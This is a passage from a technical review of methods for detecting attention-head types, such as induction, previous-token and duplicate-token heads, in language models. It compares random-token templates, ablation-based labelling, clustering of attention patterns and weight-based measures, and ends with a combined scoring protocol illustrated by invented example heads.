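The presence of a head type is the easiest result to compare across families. Xu found heads with an induction ratio of at least 50 in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, and removing them reduced accuracy on the synthetic task to 0.25% or less in all three. Balogh found heads that detect repeated tokens in three sizes of GPT-2 and in Pythia 160M. A randomly initialised model with the GPT-2 small architecture had no such heads, so the detector was responding to something the models had learned.

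It is harder to show that a model lacks a type of head. With one label per head, Pythia 410M appears to have a single induction head in its top 80, and a slightly stricter rule might have left none. The full search found 11. Before claiming that a model lacks a head type, researchers should therefore test all of its heads on more than one kind of text and check that the model can do the task.

Rankings within a model are also fairly reliable, because the vocabulary, the start token and the number of heads stay the same. The strongest induction heads in GPT-2 small have nearly identical scores in separate studies that used repeated random tokens. In Karpathy 124M, the same five heads had induction ratios of at least 50 before and after further training on OpenWebText. But these rankings apply only to the kind of text that produced them. For example, heads 1.11 and 3.0 in GPT-2 small would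 swap places in a ranking of duplicate-token heads if the test text changed from sentences to random tokens.

Shares are the least reliable comparison, because every choice of rule affects them. Raw counts also depend on these choices. At a ratio of 50, OLMoE has four induction heads and Pythia 1B has three. At a ratio of 30, OLMoE still has four but Pythia 1B has six. Plotting the counts or shares over a full range of cut-offs, with intervals, would show whether one model is higher throughout or only at some cut-offs.

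## Detectors built on natural text or on weights

The head types compared so far come from templates that researchers chose before looking at the model. A head whose behaviour fits none of the templates gets either no label or the nearest one. Other methods start from the training text, the attention patterns or the weights. They can find heads that a random-token test overlooks, but most still need a template or a person to name what they find.

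### Labelling heads by the text they help predict

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, labelled all 16 heads of a two-layer attention-only model by finding the training text for which each head mattered most. The procedure has four steps:

1. Replace one head's output with its average and run the model on 100,000 samples of its training text.
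2. Keep the 1,000 tokens whose prediction suffers most, along with the head's attention at those points.
3. Check each token against four patterns in a fixed order (induction, bracket matching, skip n-grams, n-grams) and stop at the first that fits.
4. Label the head by the pattern that explains the largest share of its tokens.

An n-gram is a common run of tokens, such as "Associated Press". A skip n-gram has a gap, as in "prevent ... from". Bracket matching covers brackets, quotation marks and pairs of words such as "neither ... nor".

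Eleven of the 16 heads were what the researchers call multigram heads, which mainly predict memorised sequences of these kinds. The other five were two induction heads, two previous-token heads and one head that attends almost entirely to the current token. An induction template would probably have given the multigram heads low scores without showing what they do. Head 1.5, for example, closes brackets and quotation marks, and that pattern explained 98% of its tokens.

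By the end of training, the patterns explained almost all the tokens for every head, but in some cases only after the researchers had read the examples. The automatic rules classified just 23.4% of the tokens for head 0.7 as bracket matching. Many of the other tokens fit similar patterns that the rules had missed, such as text in capitals between runs of spaces. The n-gram rule is also broad, since it accepts a sequence of any length that runs from the most-attended token to the next token and occurs at least twice among the examples. A high explained share is therefore weaker evidence for an n-gram head than for a bracket head.

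The label reflects the largest share, even if that is not a majority. For head 1.3, bracket matching explained 43.2% of the tokens and skip n-grams explained 32.6%, but the label leaves out the skip n-grams. The 1,000 tokens are also extreme cases, at most one token in 50,000 if the samples are at least 500 tokens long. The label therefore describes what the head does on the text where it affects the model most, and the head may do something else on an average page.

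Ablation alone can't distinguish previous-token heads from induction heads, because removing either type breaks the induction circuit and worsens the same kinds of prediction. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues separated the two types with the usual previous-token and induction scores, so even their method relied partly on templates.

The procedure needs more compute for larger models because it requires a separate run over the text for each head, which means 144 runs for GPT-2 small and 1,024 for Llama-2-7B. Reading the examples is harder to scale. The researchers compiled their list of phrases like "prevent ... from" by hand, and a larger model trained on more varied text would need a much longer list. They expect their methods to extend to larger models but tested them only on this small design. Most of the ablations in larger models described earlier, such as Xu's, removed heads that a test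 had already flagged, so they can confirm a label but can't discover a role that nobody thought to test.

### Clustering attention patterns without templates

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, avoided templates by treating attention patterns as images. They studied the 3, 7 and 15 billion parameter versions of StarCoder2, a family of open models for computer code. The inputs were Java files from outside the models' training data, each cut to 256 tokens.

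They first trained a vision model to fill in missing parts of attention patterns, using 72 million patterns with half of each one's area hidden. The model learned to summarise a pattern in 512 numbers, and training took less than 100 GPU-hours. The researchers rescaled the attention weights logarithmically beforehand, because a few tokens receive most of the attention and the model otherwise failed to learn.

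They then collected about 110,000 patterns from every head. The inputs came from ten code-completion tasks, such as predicting a variable name or a closing bracket, and one set of random tokens, with 10,000 inputs from each. A clustering algorithm grouped each head's patterns by similarity. The models have 720, 1,152 and 1,920 heads, so the largest produced 211 million patterns.

Most heads in the 3-billion-parameter model produced only a few clusters. The 7-billion model had much more variety, especially in its later layers. The 15-billion model had fewer highly varied heads than the 7-billion model, so the number of patterns per head doesn't simply rise with model size. The counts may also include clusters of random-token inputs, which would not represent anything the head does on code.

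The random tokens, used as a control, produced few recognisable structures, although one pattern closely resembled a diagonal pattern found on code. The square-shaped patterns found on code did not appear at all. This is direct evidence that random tokens fail to bring out some attention patterns. But Katzy and colleagues did not repeat the random tokens, so an induction head had nothing to match. The result therefore doesn't show which patterns would appear in the usual test, where a block of random tokens appears twice.

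A classifier that used only each head's cluster could tell correct predictions from incorrect ones with 55–70% accuracy, depending on the task, where guessing would give 50%. Switching off a few of the heads most informative for this classifier improved the models' predictions on some tasks, but switching off too many made every correct prediction wrong.

The method has a basic weakness as a detector of head types because the picture contains no tokens. A head that always attends 50 positions back produces the same diagonal stripe as an induction head reading a text that repeats every 51 tokens. An induction stripe and a duplicate-token stripe differ by one column out of 256, and the vision model tends to group diagonals together even when their positions vary. The researchers compare one cluster to an induction head because of its diagonal bands, but the cluster's strongest attention falls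 on the few tokens just before the current one, which would fit a local or previous-token head at least as well.

The clusters are also specific to each head. Cluster 3 in one head is unrelated to cluster 3 in another, so counting the heads of each type would require matching clusters across heads. The researchers describe the method as a way to find heads that deserve closer study, and it suits that purpose better than labelling. They tested it only on Java and at one text length.

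### Reading the weights

A method that uses only the weights needs no test text. Yamagiwa and colleagues, whose random-token scores for GPT-2 small appear in the counts above, developed one such method, called the projection kernel. It measures how easily one head can pass information to another.

A head reads from the vector at each position through its query, key and value weights, and writes back through its output weights. In GPT-2 small, these vectors have 768 numbers, but each of a head's weight matrices covers only 64 independent directions. If the directions that an early head writes to overlap with the directions that a later head reads from, the later head can use the early head's output. The projection kernel measures this overlap as

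$$PK = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two sets of directions, paired from the closest to the furthest apart. The value is 64 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are entirely at right angles. In three dimensions, two planes that cross in a line would score 1 if they were perpendicular and 2 if they coincided.

Unrelated heads also overlap by chance. For random directions, the expected overlap is 64²/768, or 5.33, and Yamagiwa and colleagues' formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.11. They warn against using these figures as a strict significance test, because values for real weights vary more widely, even where the weights seem unrelated.

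An older measure, the composition score that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives more weight to the strongest directions in each matrix. In a two-layer model, the projection kernel clearly linked both of the leading previous-token heads to the top induction head, while the composition score clearly linked only one of them. The projection kernel's advantage was smaller in GPT-2 small. The researchers ranked pairs of heads by each measure and checked whether the top pairs contained the 36 heads that already had labels. On a combined measure of precision and recall, the projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. A random ranking would get about 0.25, since 36 of the model's 144 heads were labelled. The weights were therefore a useful but far from reliable guide to the labelled heads.

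Those 36 labels came from the IOI study and from scores on doubled random tokens. The evaluation therefore measures how well analysis of the weights reproduces the results of input-based tests. Flagging a head that is important only in other kinds of text counts as a mistake.

The projection kernel also shows which heads are connected, but not what each head does. Head 4.7's weights linked it strongly to many earlier and later heads, which led the researchers to suspect that it attends to the current token and passes its content along. They confirmed this by running the model on doubled random tokens, where the head gave the current token 0.358 of its attention on average. That was the sixth-highest score in the model, but a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected it.

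This method cannot distinguish between some head types because it squares the cosines, which treats writing a direction and writing its exact opposite as the same thing. For example, it cannot separate name movers from negative name movers, which attend to the same names but respectively raise and lower their probability. A copying measure based on the OV circuit could separate them.

The method can also miss a connection that uses few directions. If two heads share exactly one direction and are otherwise unrelated, their score rises only from 5.33 to about 6.2, and any pair that shares several directions will outrank them. This might explain why the projection kernel gave low values to the links from duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of the S-Inhibition heads, even though the IOI study had found that those links matter.

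Weights show what a head could do, but not how often a text leads it to do so, so they can't show whether induction is a head's main function or a fallback. Heads that match meanings or sounds are also hard to find from weights if they depend on features built by the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The projection kernel ignores those layers. Many recent models also share key and value weights among several heads, which produces ties between those heads.

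Researchers have had some success reading heads' functions from weights in the first layer. Yamagiwa and colleagues cite Kamoda and colleagues, who used the first layer's QK matrices in GPT-2 small to explain how the model joins pieces of words, without running it on any text. The first layer is a favourable case because its inputs encode only tokens and their positions, while later heads take in vectors that earlier layers have changed.

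### Combining weights with text

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that weights alone do not determine which operations a model uses, because a matrix can be split into simple parts in many ways. Their method chooses a split by running the model on text. Each part reads one direction and writes one direction, and a feature of the model's internal activity switches it on or off. For GPT-2 small, they learned 442,368 parts across 72 weight matrices.

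In head 5.5, one of the IOI study's induction heads, they found a part of the query weights that is active on names and a part of the key weights that is active on tokens following names. Deleting both parts suppressed the head's induction pattern on the sentence about Mary and John. They also traced contributions from heads 3.0 and 5.5 to the S-Inhibition head 8.6. But they found no part as specific as "the token after John", so splitting the weights into parts doesn't fully explain how the head picks out the right name.

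Cao and colleagues checked the induction part with a separate induction probe and parts of head 8.6 with a probe for repeated occurrences. Their paper, published in September 2026, is among the most recent work of this kind, and it still uses text to learn the parts and test inputs to confirm what they do.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues combined weights and text differently, by estimating how sensitive the model's loss is to small changes in one head's weights:

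$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(v)] - \ell(v^*)\big)$$

Here $v^*$ is the head's trained weights, $v$ is a random setting close to them, $\ell$ is the loss on a chosen body of text, and $n\beta$ is a scaling constant. Roughly, a higher value means that the head's weights hold more information about that text. The researchers tracked this value through training and grouped the heads by the shape of their curves. The groups matched the head types from the ablation study, even though the grouping used no templates. The final values alone could not group the heads with confidence, so the method needs copies of the model saved throughout training, which few developers of large models release. Someone also still has to name the groups.

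### Objections to natural text

Natural text shows more of what heads do, but each behaviour may occur only rarely. Yamagiwa and colleagues had this problem when interpreting heads through the words most closely aligned with their output weights. For head 10.6 in GPT-2 small, many of these words concerned politics. To check whether heads promote their words, they averaged each head's effect on token probabilities over OpenWebText. Most contexts were unrelated to a head's words, so the averages were not meaningful. Conditional scores avoid this dilution only if the researcher already knows which positions to include.

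Word pairs that the model has memorized can also make induction scores misleading. Suppose "Associated Press" appears twice in a news article. At the second "Associated", the model could predict "Press" by induction, or because it has learned that the two words go together. A head that attends to the first "Press" will get a good induction score even if the model would make the same prediction without that head.

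Ablation helps to separate the two explanations but introduces its own bias. If the model can predict "Press" from memory, removing the induction head will barely change the loss on that token, so it won't be among the 1,000 worst affected. The selected examples will therefore over-represent text that the model couldn't have memorised, such as unusual names. A simple check is whether the model already gave "Press" a high probability after the first "Associated". If it did, the second occurrence is poor evidence of induction.

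The choice of corpus also affects the result. The two induction heads in Wang, Hoogland and colleagues' model, 1.6 and 1.7, had nearly identical sensitivity values on the training text, but head 1.6 had a clearly higher value on code from GitHub. The ablation examples were consistent with this difference, since removing head 1.6 did the most harm on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. A researcher who used only the general training text might have treated the two heads as interchangeable.

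It also matters whether the model has seen the test text before. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues used training text, which suits finding out what a head learned to do, but memorization could easily affect the scores. Katzy and colleagues excluded their models' training data, which reduces that problem, though common phrases can still appear in both the training data and the test text. Random tokens remain the cleanest way to rule out memorization, so it makes sense to keep them as one of several tests.

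### A combined protocol

The protocol below combines steps from separate studies to find the heads that do induction in one model. It uses the same template and averaging rule throughout.

1. Score every head on doubled random tokens. Yamagiwa and colleagues drew only token IDs up to 20,000, to leave out most rare tokens.
2. Score every head on repeated natural text, as in Adler and colleagues' experiment. Use blocks of the same length as the random ones, so that the distance between copies doesn't change.
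3. Score every head on ordinary text, using only positions where the current token has occurred before. Pouw and colleagues did this with real speech prompts. Separate the positions where copying gives the right next token from those where it doesn't.
4. Subtract a chance baseline from each score. Oskin's baseline, the head's average attention at the same distance, is better than an even spread because it allows for heads that favour nearby tokens.
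5. Compare the three rankings, by rank correlation as Adler and colleagues did or by the overlap between top-50 lists as Pouw and colleagues did.
6. Remove the heads near the top of any ranking and measure the loss on fresh text. Compare the damage with several random sets of heads from the same layers, since Xu's random sets gave very different results. Then read the tokens that suffer most, as Wang, Hoogland and colleagues did, to look for roles outside the template.
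7. Report the test text, template, averaging rule and cut-off with every count, and publish the scores. The recounts of GPT-2 small in the previous section were possible only because Yamagiwa and colleagues had listed their top scores.

The first five steps take little compute, because one run of the model on each text scores every head. Ablation needs a run for each head or group of heads, so limiting it to the heads near the top of a ranking saves most of that compute. However, a head that scores low on all three texts is then never ablated. Ablating a random sample of those heads would give some idea of how many the protocol misses.

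Three invented heads show how the results might look. Each attention score is the raw score minus the baseline. For example, head B has a raw score of 0.04 and a baseline of 0.03 on ordinary text, so its attention score is 0.01.

| | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled random tokens | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Repeated natural text | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary text, where a match exists | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
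| Rise in loss at those positions after removal | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

Head A does induction on all three texts, and the model relies on it. Head B looks like a fallback, since it does induction on random tokens but mostly stops when the text contains real words. Removing it does no measurable harm, but another head could be compensating, and removing A and B together would test for that. Head C seems to match only when the text contains real words, as a head that copies whole words might.

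With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector finds two induction heads on the random tokens, A and B, and two on the repeated natural text, A and C. It finds none on ordinary text, because even head A responds to only some of the repeats there. If a paper reported "two induction heads" without naming the text or listing the heads, readers could not tell that the second head depends on which of the two texts was used.
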